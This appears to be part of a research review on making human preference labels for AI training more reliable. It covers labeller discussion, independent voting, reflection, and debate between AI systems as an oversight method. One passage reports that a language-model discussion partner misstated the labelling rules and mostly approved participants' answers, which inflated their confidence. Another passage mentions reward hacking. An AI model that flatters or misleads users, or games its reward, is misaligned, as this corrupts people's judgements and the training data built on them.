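A written counter-argument can't be adapted to each reader's particular mistake. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) therefore put workers with opposing answers into live, one-to-one chats in *Cicero*. They first taught the workers to recognise a good argument and gave each rule in the guidelines a short name that was easy to cite. Workers could discuss the same question with several partners in turn, so a lone dissenter could win them over one by one.

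Accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points among 38 workers who discussed the relation questions, compared with 6.8 points among 12 who read a single written counter-argument, a statistically significant difference. Chen and colleagues reused the earlier 20 sentences and added three new ones, so workers becoming more willing to answer yes could again explain part of the gain. Live discussion took an average of 225 seconds of a worker's time, compared with 14 seconds for reading a counter-argument and reconsidering.

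The researchers read the transcripts to find out why workers had changed their relation labels. They attributed 79% of the changes to a persuasive argument, 18% to a better understanding of the rules and 3% to agreement about what a concept meant. Workers who had taken part in the discussions did slightly better on new questions afterwards, but the difference was not significant. The discussions may therefore have corrected particular labels without improving the workers' labelling in general.

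Live discussion had its most impressive result in a word game based on *Codenames*. Players had to find the one word in a list that was related to a positive clue but to none of the negative clues. In a practice question with the positive clues "suit" and "tie", the candidates were "business", "card" and "knot". The negative clue "corporation" ruled out "business" and "speed" ruled out "knot", which left "card". The accuracy of 12 workers rose from 66.7% to 98.8% after discussion. Before the experiment, Chen and colleagues had checked with expert testers that every question had a single best answer, so each dispute involved at least one mistake that somebody could point out. The task had no comparison group and only seven questions, and each worker took part in about six discussions.

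### Sorting items before anyone talks

If discussion helps with only some disputes, it would be useful to identify those disputes in advance. Chen and Zhang (2023) tried to do this from the ratings alone in *Judgment Sieve*. They asked each person to mark a range of acceptable ratings on a scale instead of a single point. A wide range suggests that the person finds the item ambiguous, and ranges in different places suggest that people disagree.

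An item's ambiguity score is the average width of its ranges. The disagreement score starts from how much of one person's range another person's range covers. Wide ranges overlap more by chance, so Chen and Zhang subtract the expected overlap, which they take to be the width of the other range:

agreement of A with B = (length of overlap ÷ width of A's range) − width of B's range

Disagreement is each person's total agreement with everyone else, averaged over all raters, with the sign reversed. Suppose two people rate the toxicity of the comment "Look it up on google yourself" on a scale from 0 to 1. If one marks 0.1 to 0.3 and the other 0.6 to 0.8, ambiguity is 0.2 and disagreement is 0.2. Both are fairly sure, but their views differ. If both mark 0.1 to 0.9, ambiguity rises to 0.8 and disagreement falls to −0.2, because neither is sure how toxic the comment is.

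If an item's ambiguity score is above a set threshold, the organiser adds context, such as the post that a comment was replying to. If disagreement about the item is above a separate threshold, a new group rates it, discusses it and writes a general guideline to prevent similar disputes. The organiser adds the guideline to everyone's instructions, collects new ratings, and repeats the process if necessary.

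Chen and Zhang tested the two remedies on 50 pairs of words rated for similarity and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages rated for toxicity. Separate groups of 25 workers rated the items with the original instructions, with context, or with the new guidelines. Each worker rated ten items, so every item had five ratings per condition. Another 40 people held the discussions and wrote the guidelines. The experiment therefore tested whether guidelines that come out of a discussion help other people agree, not whether the discussion changes the minds of those who take part.

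In the 10% of items with the most disagreement, the guidelines cut disagreement by 22.2% for word similarity and 11.2% for toxicity. In the 10% with the most ambiguity, context cut ambiguity by 21.4% for word similarity and 25.7% for toxicity. Each result is based on only five items. Items with extreme scores also tend to get less extreme scores when new people rate them, even when nothing else changes. The researchers did not measure this effect by repeating the ratings with the original instructions. But disagreement on the most disputed items did not fall significantly when raters had context instead of guidelines, which suggests that the guidelines had some effect of their own.

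The remedies worked less well when everybody got them for every item. Context raised average disagreement by 2.06% for word similarity and 3.54% for toxicity, though neither increase was significant by the researchers' standard. This may be because people who know what a comment was replying to can form firmer opinions about it, and those opinions can conflict. The guidelines had no significant effect across all items, and on the most disputed word pairs they made people less sure of their ratings.

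To estimate what a targeted approach would achieve, Chen and Zhang combined ratings they had already collected, using those made with context for the most ambiguous 10% of items, those made with guidelines for the most disputed 10%, and the original ratings for the rest. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell slightly, but neither fall was significant once the untreated items were included. Because at least 80% of the items kept their original ratings, even a real improvement would have been hard to detect.

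All of these results measure agreement, because neither task had an answer key. One group wrote the guideline "Antonyms (light/dark, good/evil) are similar." Another group could have written the opposite rule, and later raters might have agreed with each other just as much. Such a guideline defines how to use the word "similar" but doesn't show that either side was mistaken.

### A language model as the discussion partner

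Khadar and colleagues replaced the human partner with a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, to avoid having to get several people online at once. They instructed it to ask people Socratic questions about their reasoning and not to use outside knowledge. Each of 133 participants labelled one sarcasm item and one relation item from the 2018 experiment, discussed both with the model, and could then change either label. This is closer to guided reflection than to deliberation, since no second labeller contributed a view.

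Participants switched 23.9% of their relation labels but only 6.2% of their sarcasm labels. Of the 71 relation labels with a known answer, 38 (53.5%) were right before the chat and 46 (64.8%) were right afterwards. All of the gain came from sentences that did not express the relation, where correct labels rose from 20 to 29 out of 45. On sentences that did express it, correct labels fell from 18 to 17 out of 26.

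The model may have caused part of this shift by misrepresenting the task. Some of its messages to participants required a sentence to state the relation explicitly, although the guidelines also allow relations that a reader can infer. That advice pushes people towards "not expressed" whether or not that label is right. Khadar and colleagues describe such mistakes as rare but report that some participants changed their labels because of them.

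Confidence rose more than accuracy. Across both tasks, participants were "very sure" of 57.5% of their labels before the chat and 85.3% afterwards. The model's most common type of message approved the participant's label, and several participants said they felt validated. One complained that it was possible to "steam roll the AI". A developer who gave more weight to confident labels would give some labels extra weight partly because the labeller had talked to an agreeable chatbot.

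Khadar and colleagues compare these results favourably with the 2018 discussions between people, in which accuracy and confidence hardly changed. The comparison is weak because the 2018 figures include texts that nobody discussed, while every participant in the new study discussed both items. The new study also had no group that reconsidered without the model, so some participants might have corrected themselves just by rereading the sentence.

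### From classification to preference labels

In these five studies, people classified or rated short texts, or picked a word from a list. None of the studies had people discuss pairs of chatbot answers like those used in RLHF. In the ibuprofen example, the false claim about the two drugs resembles the errors that discussion corrected, while whether to send the patient to a pharmacist is more like the cases that workers called subjective. A preference label covers both issues with one choice, so labellers could agree that the claim is false and still choose different answers.

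Preference labellers may also have fewer rules to cite when they argue. In Chen and colleagues' relation task, 75% of the discussions that ended in the right answer cited one of the named rules, although citing a rule did not make agreement more likely. Labellers whose only guide is the word "helpful" are more likely to face the fuzzy definitions that were associated with failure in the 2018 experiment. Many of their disputes are also about length, and discussion cannot show that a long answer about a necklace is objectively better than a short one.

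Even where discussion works, its cost limits its use. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping it for the hardest items, such as those in a demanding test set. They think collecting a larger number of noisy labels may be better value for ordinary training data.

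## When does discussion beat collecting more independent votes?

A developer who wants a more reliable label can pay labellers to talk to each other, or pay more of them to vote separately. Separate votes are much cheaper, but they reduce only random error. When many labellers make the same mistake, discussion may be worth the extra cost.

### What extra votes can fix

Suppose three labellers each independently pick the right answer with probability p. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.7, this gives 0.343 + 0.441, or 78.4%. A majority of five is right 83.7% of the time, and a majority of seven 87.4%. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785, showing that if p is above one half, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of votes grows, and if p is below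 one half, it approaches zero. With p = 0.4, for example, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time.

Condorcet's theorem assumes independent voters. Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, point out that voters who imitate others reduce the effective size of the group. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth:

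effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two labellers' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which for n independent votes is the variance of a single vote divided by n. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Seven votes with ρ = 0.5 are therefore worth 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75 independent votes, and a thousand would still be worth less than two.

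The effective number of votes measures how stable the tally is, not how often the majority is right. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) predicts the majority's accuracy using a model in which some items are easy and others mislead most voters. The higher ρ is, the more the items differ. If voters are right 70% of the time on average and ρ is 0.5, the majority of seven voters is right 72.1% of the time in this model, compared with 87.4% if the voters are independent.

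Yang and colleagues tested the model on juries made up of repeated votes from a single language model on which of two outputs was better. On one dataset, the correlation between errors was at least 0.94 for Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax models. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Human labellers are probably less alike than repeated samples from one model, but they still share habits, such as preferring longer answers.

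### What changes when people talk

Discussion lets labellers share facts and challenge bad reasoning. For example, a labeller might explain how ibuprofen and lisinopril interact, or ask someone who prefers the longer answer whether they checked any of its claims.

But useful facts don't always come up in discussion. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, tasks in which each member of a group has some evidence that the others lack, and only the combined evidence identifies the best option. Most groups fail to find that option, partly because they spend their time discussing what everyone already knew.

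Discussion also makes people's errors more alike. If it raises the correlation between five labellers' errors from 0.1 to 0.8, their votes drop from being worth 3.6 independent votes to 1.2. Five independent labellers who are each right 70% of the time reach 83.7% accuracy by majority vote. If they talk until they all agree, their answer has to be right more than 83.7% of the time to beat that vote. Discussion that raised individual accuracy from 70% to 80% would therefore leave the group less accurate than a vote without discussion, even though each labeller had improved.

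People's answers can converge even without discussion. Mercier and Claidière describe a 2011 experiment in which groups of 12 people estimated quantities, and some participants saw the group's average before revising their answers. Their individual estimates improved but became less diverse, which reduces the benefit of averaging.

Conformity is easiest to measure in AI systems, because researchers can control each group member's beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of three copies of one language model judge debates. They first instructed some copies to hold true background beliefs and others false ones. When the panel discussed the case, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time and judges in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were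 53.8% and 5.1%.

When the panel consisted of copies of one model, minority judges who had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those who had the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven judges drawn from several different models, minority judges abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and switched from a wrong answer to the right one 27.8% of the time. Copies of one model are an extreme case of a group with shared errors, so these rates may not apply to people. However, discussion after a debate did not improve accuracy in the study's human panels either.

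### One minute of talk in an auditorium

The best-known evidence in favour of discussion comes from an experiment at a public event in Buenos Aires. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked 5,180 people eight general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Participants had 20 seconds to answer each question alone. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Afterwards, everyone answered all eight questions alone again.

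The main analysis covers the 280 groups with complete data, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 initial answers. Four group answers took as much labour as 80 individual ones, counting the time participants first spent alone but not the time of the moderators who wrote down the answers, so discussion took far less labour than polling 1,400 people. But one group answer was no better than the average of five initial answers, and the average of two group answers was no better than the average of ten initial ones.

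Averaging 1,400 answers did worse because many people were wrong in the same direction. The groups' answers were less biased than the averages of their members' initial answers. A second chance to think explains little of the gain, since revising answers to the undiscussed questions reduced the error of their averages by less than 3%. The groups' answers were also more accurate than the medians of their members' initial answers. Medians are not sensitive to outliers, so the groups' advantage did not come only from ignoring wild guesses that can distort an average.

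Discussion made answers within a group more alike but increased the differences between groups, so it helps to take revised answers from different groups. Navajas and colleagues found that the average of five revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of all the initial answers in the auditorium. A developer could do the same with labels by having several small groups discuss an item separately and then taking one vote from each group.

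In a follow-up laboratory study of 100 students, the average of four group answers again beat the average of the auditorium's initial answers. The students reported that they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together rather than averaged their guesses.

*Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau et al., 2025) repeated the experiment in text chatrooms with 125 groups of four. Two of the original researchers worked on both studies, so this isn't a fully independent replication. The groups' answers had 39% less error than the averages of their members' initial answers. Members contributed about equally regardless of how accurate or confident they were, so the gain probably didn't come from a few dominant speakers.

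A second experiment randomly assigned 60 groups either to combine their initial numbers or to break the question into parts. For example, a group might estimate the Eiffel Tower's height by treating it as a building of about 100 storeys, each 3.5 metres high. Groups that broke the question into parts made smaller errors, although the difference was modest (p = 0.04). In a third experiment, people who used this method in groups improved more than people who used it alone.

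Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether these findings extend to questions with categorical answers, and a choice between answers A and B is categorical. When people estimate a number, guesses that are too high can offset guesses that are too low, but every wrong vote for B adds to B's total. A group estimating a tower's height can also settle on a number that nobody proposed at first, whereas a group choosing between A and B has only those two options.

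### When somebody can prove the answer

Mercier and Claidière tested discussion on questions with a limited set of answers, as well as on numerical estimates. At a science festival in 11 French towns, they gathered 1,958 people in 33 groups averaging nearly 60 members. Each group worked on one problem. Members thought in silence for five minutes, then talked for ten with the people sitting around them.

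In one problem, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John isn't, and the question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried John, and if she isn't, married Paul is looking at her. Most people first answered that they couldn't tell, because they didn't know whether Linda is married. The share who answered correctly rose from 12% before discussion to 84% afterwards. On a second problem, about the price of a sweet and a baguette, it rose from 41% to 91%.

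Before discussion, a majority had the right answer in only two of the 13 groups that worked on these two problems, but afterwards a majority had it in all 13. More independent votes on the first problem would only have made the wrong answer more certain. Every group discussed its problem, so this experiment can't separate the effect of discussion from that of extra time. But in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, groups who saw their neighbours' answers but could not talk improved more slowly.

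The results were weaker for facts that nobody in the room could prove. When groups estimated the number of lifts in the Empire State Building, most people first guessed too low, and the average answer moved closer to the truth in all six groups. When they estimated the number of goals scored at the 2010 football World Cup, the average individual error fell from 96 to 52 because people's answers moved closer together. But the average answer was no more accurate, improving in two groups and getting worse in the other two.

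The large groups were also more likely than a small labelling group to include someone who already knew the answer. If 12% of people know it, a group of 60 contains about seven of them, but a random group of five has only a 47% chance of containing at least one. If nobody does, somebody has to work out the answer during the discussion, or the group may become more confident in the wrong one.

### Letting the more confident person decide

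Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, studied what two people gain from telling each other how sure they are. Each participant watched two brief displays and decided which contained a faint target. If the members of a pair disagreed, they discussed it and gave a joint answer. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, meaning how reliably their choices followed small differences in contrast. In their model, people share only their choice and their confidence, and a pair can reach a sensitivity of

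s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

where s₁ and s₂ are the members' individual sensitivities. If both have a sensitivity of 1, the pair reaches 1.41, but if one has 1 and the other 0.3, the pair reaches only 0.92, and the better member should decide alone. Sharing confidence pays off only if the weaker member is at least about 41% as sensitive as the stronger one.

The results matched the model. In the first experiment, 15 pairs with similar abilities did significantly better than their better members. In the second, this advantage disappeared on trials where the researchers secretly made the task harder for one person. Pairs who learned the correct answers but could not talk gained nothing. Pairs who could talk but never learned the correct answers did gain, which is encouraging for preference labels because labellers rarely find out whether they were right.

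*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) showed that pairs can get this gain without talking. Koriat gave 38 people the same kind of visual task individually, matched them into 19 pairs afterward, and used the more confident person's answer as the pair's answer. This rule was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Adding a third person raised the figure to 71.9%.

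But the rule backfired on comparisons of lines and shapes that most people misjudged. The more confident answer was right only 19.9% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the pair's better performer and 25.2% for the worse one. Koriat found that people are more confident in answers that many others also choose, whether or not those answers are true. He expects the more confident of two people to be right about whether Norway's capital is Oslo or Copenhagen, but wrong about whether Australia's is Canberra or Sydney.

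Weighting votes by confidence has the same weakness. If labellers' errors are independent and their confidence is accurate, the best weight for a vote is ln(c / (1 − c)), where c is the labeller's probability of being right. A labeller who is 90% sure gets a weight of 2.2, and two who are 60% sure get 0.4 each, so the confident one should outvote the other two. But if all three are judging a polished but false answer, the confident labeller may be the one most impressed by the polish.

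### Fifteen votes or one discussion

In the Buenos Aires experiment, a one-minute discussion among five people took 300 seconds of labour, as much as 15 individual answers of 20 seconds each. Suppose a developer can use either method to label each pair of chatbot answers, and that every pair has a correct label. Suppose also that each labeller is right 80% of the time on ordinary pairs but only 30% of the time on misleading ones, such as those where the false answer is better written.

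The majority of fifteen separate votes is right on 99.6% of ordinary pairs but only 5.0% of misleading ones. Suppose a discussion produces the right label on 90% of ordinary pairs and 60% of misleading ones. These assumed figures represent a discussion that corrects many shared errors but sometimes persuades a group to choose the wrong label. The table shows how the better option depends on the share of misleading pairs.

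| Misleading pairs | Error correlation (ρ) | Effective votes out of 15 | Accuracy of 15 votes | Accuracy of one discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 15 | 99.6% | 90.0% |
| 5% | 0.07 | 7.7 | 94.9% | 88.5% |
| 15% | 0.16 | 4.6 | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| 30% | 0.23 | 3.5 | 71.2% | 81.0% |

Collecting more independent votes is better when fewer than about 15% of the pairs are misleading, and discussion is better above that. This threshold depends heavily on how well discussion corrects shared errors. If groups got only 30% of misleading pairs right, the same as a single labeller, discussion would be better only when more than 28% of the pairs were misleading.

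Making discussion more expensive hardly moves the break-even point, because 15 votes already label almost every ordinary pair correctly and extra votes make the labels on misleading pairs less accurate. The price matters more if the developer could spend the money on labelling other pairs. Fifteen votes could label five pairs with three votes each. If 15% of pairs are misleading, these labels would be right 79.4% of the time, compared with 85.5% for a single discussed label. Five slightly worse labels are often more useful for training than one better label, unless the mistakes all favour the same fault, such as length, which the reward model would then learn to reward.

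A developer could try to save money by collecting three votes on every pair and discussing only those on which labellers split. In this example, labellers would split on 63% of misleading pairs and 48% of ordinary ones, so if 15% of all pairs were misleading, only 19% of the discussed pairs would be. About a third of misleading pairs would never be discussed, because all three labellers would choose the same wrong answer. To find out how common such pairs are, the developer would need experts to check a random sample, including pairs on which everyone agreed.

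## Does thinking longer alone make a preference more reliable?

Reflection needs only one labeller, so it is easier to organise than a discussion. But studies of reflection cover three interventions, which researchers often combine: giving labellers more time, making them write down their reasons, and asking questions that draw out what they care about. Evidence that one of these helps is only weak evidence that the other two do.

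### A second guess

In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people general-knowledge questions with numerical answers and then had them guess again. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be closer to the truth than either guess, and the gain was larger when the second guess came three weeks later. Steyvers cites a 2010 study by Hourihan and Benjamin as further evidence of the effect.

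Suppose each guess contains a lasting error b, which comes from what the person wrongly believes, and a fluctuation with standard deviation s, which changes from one occasion to the next. If the fluctuations are independent, then

expected squared error of the average of n guesses = b² + s²/n

With b = 8 and s = 6, a single guess has a typical error of 10, the square root of 64 + 36. Averaging two guesses reduces it to 9.1, but averaging more guesses can never bring it below 8. A delay between guesses helps because someone who remembers her first guess will tend to repeat it, including its error.

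The gain comes from combining both guesses. Vul and Pashler's participants were no more accurate on their second guess than on their first, so replacing the first with the second would not have improved accuracy. Similarly, in the discussion experiments, people who reconsidered alone improved little or not at all.

When the choice is between two answers, the equivalent is to have the labeller choose on several occasions and take the majority. If she picks her usual favourite 80% of the time, the majority of three independent choices would match it about 90% of the time. This makes her label more repeatable, but if her usual favourite is the polished answer with the false sentence, it also makes the wrong label more likely.

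### The same moral choice in ten sessions

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how much people waver on difficult choices. They asked participants recruited on Prolific to decide which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and the number of people who depended on them. Each session had 60 choices, and participants could complete ten sessions in two weeks. Six of the choices came up in every session, with the patients and features in a different order. The analysis covers 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second, all of whom gave at least 300 answers.

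The researchers defined stability as the share of a person's answers to a choice that matched their more frequent answer, so the minimum is 50%. In the second study, stability was above 99% for the three choices that nearly everyone agreed on and 86% to 88% for the three controversial ones. Of the 52 participants, 47 changed their answer to at least one of the six choices.

These figures look high partly because an answer counts as stable if it matches the person's majority answer. Given how much participants differed from each other, two randomly chosen answers from one person to the same controversial choice would match only about 80% of the time. That is still higher than the 68% in the small retest of preferences between chatbot answers.

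Haste doesn't seem to explain why participants changed their answers. On one controversial choice, they took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it, and the other two controversial choices showed the same pattern. The extra thought didn't necessarily cause the changes, because close choices take longer and are also easier to tip either way. Using estimates of how much weight each participant gave to each feature, Boerstler and colleagues found that answers were less stable when the two patients scored about equally (correlation 0.43).

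Giving people an immediate chance to reconsider did not reveal the problem either. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice in a window before continuing, and they went back less than 2% of the time. A developer who adds an "Are you sure?" button would probably miss most of the instability that a new session a few days later would expose.

UK AISI's research agenda suggests that labellers should ideally decide quickly on both very easy and very hard choices. More time adds little when the answer is obvious, and may add just as little when the labeller can't tell the options apart. If so, a fixed minimum time per label would waste effort on both kinds of choice. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign how long labellers spend on each choice, which Boerstler and colleagues did not do.

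### When giving reasons makes a choice worse

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who had analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with the experts than students who had not. In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than the choices of students who did neither.

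But a student who disagrees with an expert about jam hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Wilson himself raised this objection in a later paper, *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), which used people's own satisfaction as the test. The researchers showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half the students, chosen at random, wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters and picked one to take home.

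Of the 21 students who had not given reasons, 20 took an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons. The researchers phoned the students an average of 25 days later and asked, among other things, whether they had hung the poster up and how much they liked it. Those who had given reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied, although both groups had liked their posters equally when they chose them.

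Wilson and colleagues think people find it easy to say what they like about a joke about a cat but hard to explain the appeal of a Monet. Students gave an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, and their ratings closely followed the reasons they had written. The researchers suggest that a few weeks later, the reasons had faded and the students had gone back to judging posters in their usual way.

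The evidence for the last step is indirect, because the students did not choose again. Students who gave reasons and still took an art poster were also less satisfied than those who took one without giving reasons, and a return to an original preference for art doesn't explain that. The researchers caution that comparisons by poster type involve very few people, grouped by their own choices.

### When reasons help and when they mislead

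A second guess draws on the same knowledge as the first, but averaging the two cancels some random error. Writing down reasons leads people to give more weight to whatever is easy to put into words. If this pushes most people in the same direction, as it did with the posters, it creates a systematic error.

Giving reasons should do less harm, and may help, when the considerations that should decide the judgment are easy to put into words. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener, which people probably like for much the same reasons they would write down. Factual questions with written rules are similar. In the *MicroTalk* experiment, workers who justified their answers were more accurate even before they read a counter-argument, although this may be partly because careless workers dropped out.

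Giving reasons probably changes people's preferences less when they know the subject well. Among students who had taken few art courses, those who gave reasons rated the art posters 5.56 out of 9 and the humorous ones 6.08, while those who did not give reasons rated them 7.39 and 3.63. The differences were much smaller among students who had taken more art courses, but this effect of art training could be due to chance (p = 0.10). People who know a subject well tend to think of reasons that all support the same preference, so it matters less which ones come to mind first.

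Analysing reasons for longer may not undo the disruption it causes to people's attitudes. Wilson and colleagues mention another study in which people who analysed their reasons four times changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once. Focusing on a feeling without trying to explain it does not disrupt attitudes in the same way.

A labeller who has to justify her choice in the ibuprofen example might check whether the two drugs interact, because a false claim is an obvious reason to reject an answer. If both answers were accurate, the same requirement could favour the longer one, because "it covers more" is easier to write than an explanation of why the shorter answer feels more trustworthy. This prediction is extrapolated from the studies of jam and posters, and it would be easy to test by asking only half of the labellers for reasons.

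### Written justifications in preference data

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) released a preference dataset with a written justification for each choice. Three to five labellers compared the two answers in each pair, stated how much better one was, and explained why. They could not call the answers equally good, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences.

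Before filtering, agreement on these preferences had a weighted kappa of 0.489, slightly higher than the 0.465 for the helpfulness ratings in the original HelpSteer2. This comparison can't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the two tasks use different scales. All the labellers also wrote justifications, so there was no control group that chose answers without them.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the justifications help to train a model that judges answers. One version learned to write out a human justification before naming the better answer, and it scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 comparisons. Another version learned only to name the better answer and scored 90.0. The researchers suggest that a model can work out the reasons for a preference more effectively on its own than by imitating people's explanations. They add that the result might differ with a dataset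 from another domain, of another size or with more structured guidance for labellers.

The justifications may still help a person who checks the labels. For example, if a labeller praises a false claim, the reviewer can see that the label is based on a mistake, which the label alone would not show.

### Questions that draw out a preference

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, had a language model interview people about their values. In the first study, 21 participants judged whether a character in a simulated orchard behaved respectfully as it picked apples around three others, each with its own plot. The interview went as follows:

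1. The participant saw a few varied examples and explained whether each was respectful.
2. The model guessed which features she was relying on, such as whether the character stayed on its own plot, and suggested others she might consider.
3. She replied to these suggestions. If they had changed her mind, she went through the examples again.
4. The model asked her about the example it was least sure how to classify.

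A language model then served as her personal reward model, using the whole conversation to classify new scenes on her behalf. Its accuracy was 68%, compared with 59% for a version that received explained examples but no reflective dialogue. These figures give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful scenes, so guessing would score 50%. In a second study, nine participants decided what a driverless car should do when someone was bound to be harmed. Accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it, although the 95% confidence interval for the gain was wide, from 4 to 27 percentage points.

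Blair and colleagues conclude that structured reflection is beneficial, but their results show only that the conversation helps predict a participant's labels. Participants labelled the test scenes after the dialogue, and several had revised their idea of respect in response to the model's suggestions. If a participant adopts a criterion that the model suggested, it appears in both the transcript and her later labels, so prediction improves whether she has discovered what she values or only accepted a suggestion.

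In one of the two studies, small neural networks trained on 30 ordinary labels from each participant were more accurate than the dialogue. They reached 79% accuracy on the car dilemmas, compared with the dialogue's 65%. At the participants' average speed, 30 labels on these dilemmas took about 7 minutes, while the dialogue took more than 18. The networks did have the advantage of a ready-made list of each dilemma's features. In the orchard, where participants disagreed more and used a wider variety of criteria, the dialogue reached 68% and the networks 59%.

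Active learning, which asks people about the examples a model finds hardest to classify, can be affected by the instability that Boerstler and colleagues measured. The choices a person finds hardest reveal the most about how she weighs one consideration against another, but they are also the ones she wavers on most. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) therefore advises developers to consider how much people's answers are likely to vary before using it.

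### Is the considered answer the truer one?

When a labeller changes her answer after reflection, she may have corrected a mistake, switched for another reason and justified it afterwards, or formed a new preference on the spot from whatever the questions brought to mind. Her explanation can't show which of these happened, and asking her again gives better evidence. In the choice-blindness experiment, people wrote reasons for choices they had never made as fluently as for their real ones.

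| What happened | Asked again weeks later, without prompts | Asked through a different set of questions |
|---|---|---|
| She corrected a mistake | The new answer lasts | She reaches the same answer |
| She found a justification afterwards | The answer may last, but the stated reason doesn't predict her choices on new pairs | The reason changes more easily than the answer |
| She formed a preference on the spot | The answer drifts back or changes again | The answer depends on what the questions emphasise |

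The existing studies cover only parts of this table. The poster experiment followed people for several weeks but measured their satisfaction instead of repeating the choice. Boerstler and colleagues repeated the choices but did not ask anyone to reflect between sessions. Their results show why a retest needs a comparison group, because many people would change their answer to a difficult question even without being asked to reflect.

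Suppose labellers are randomly split into two groups to compare the same pair of answers, A and B. In the first group, 60% choose B. The second group is asked to write down reasons before choosing, and 45% choose B. A month later, both groups judge the pair again, this time without being asked for reasons. If the first group is still at 60%, the effect of writing reasons was temporary if the second group has also risen to 60%, and lasting if it is still at 45%. Where labellers disagree about a fact, an expert can check whether writing reasons moved them towards the correct answer.

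Some labellers are indifferent between the options, so neither answer is more correct for them. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who is indifferent between two patients may choose differently each time, even if she weighs their features in exactly the same way. Thinking longer might make her choice firmer, but it would not correct an error.

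## How is debate between AI systems meant to make hard judgements easier?

Reflection and discussion can't give labellers a fact that none of them knows, or the time to read a 600-page report. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes getting the missing information from two AI systems that argue against each other. The systems may know far more than the judge, who only has to follow the argument.

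### From a question to a reward

The protocol has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

With the ibuprofen pair, the labeller still makes one choice between A and B, but first the system defending A quotes the false sentence in B and the system defending B replies. The labeller's verdict replaces the preference label. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training a reward model to predict these verdicts and using it to judge most debates. They expect the reward model to need less data than the debaters because they assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

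The debaters can be copies of one model that practises against itself, as programs for the board game Go do. After training, the model can answer users' questions without a debate. If it kept losing debates when it made false statements during training, it should have learned to avoid them.

In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Researchers who test the method, however, usually assign one debater the wrong answer. The judge's instructions also vary. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding whichever debater said "the most useful true thing". Under a stricter set of instructions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study with AI judges, the system that answers the question wins if its original answer is correct, and its opponent wins if not. Some researchers also use "debate" for methods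 in which several models discuss a question and vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats these as a separate approach because they have no judge to persuade.

### How a dispute narrows to one passage

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the Alaska debater has no answer, Bali wins. The debate never covered beaches, prices or jet lag, but a skilled debater with a stronger objection to Bali would have used it. One line of argument between good debaters is therefore evidence about all the lines they did not pursue. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate a professional's moves in Go can still see who won the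 game.

The same approach could work for a document that is too long to read. Suppose a 600-page report on 20 hospitals concludes that a new ward routine reduced patient falls. One debater, the defender, argues that the evidence supports this conclusion, and the other, the challenger, argues that it does not.

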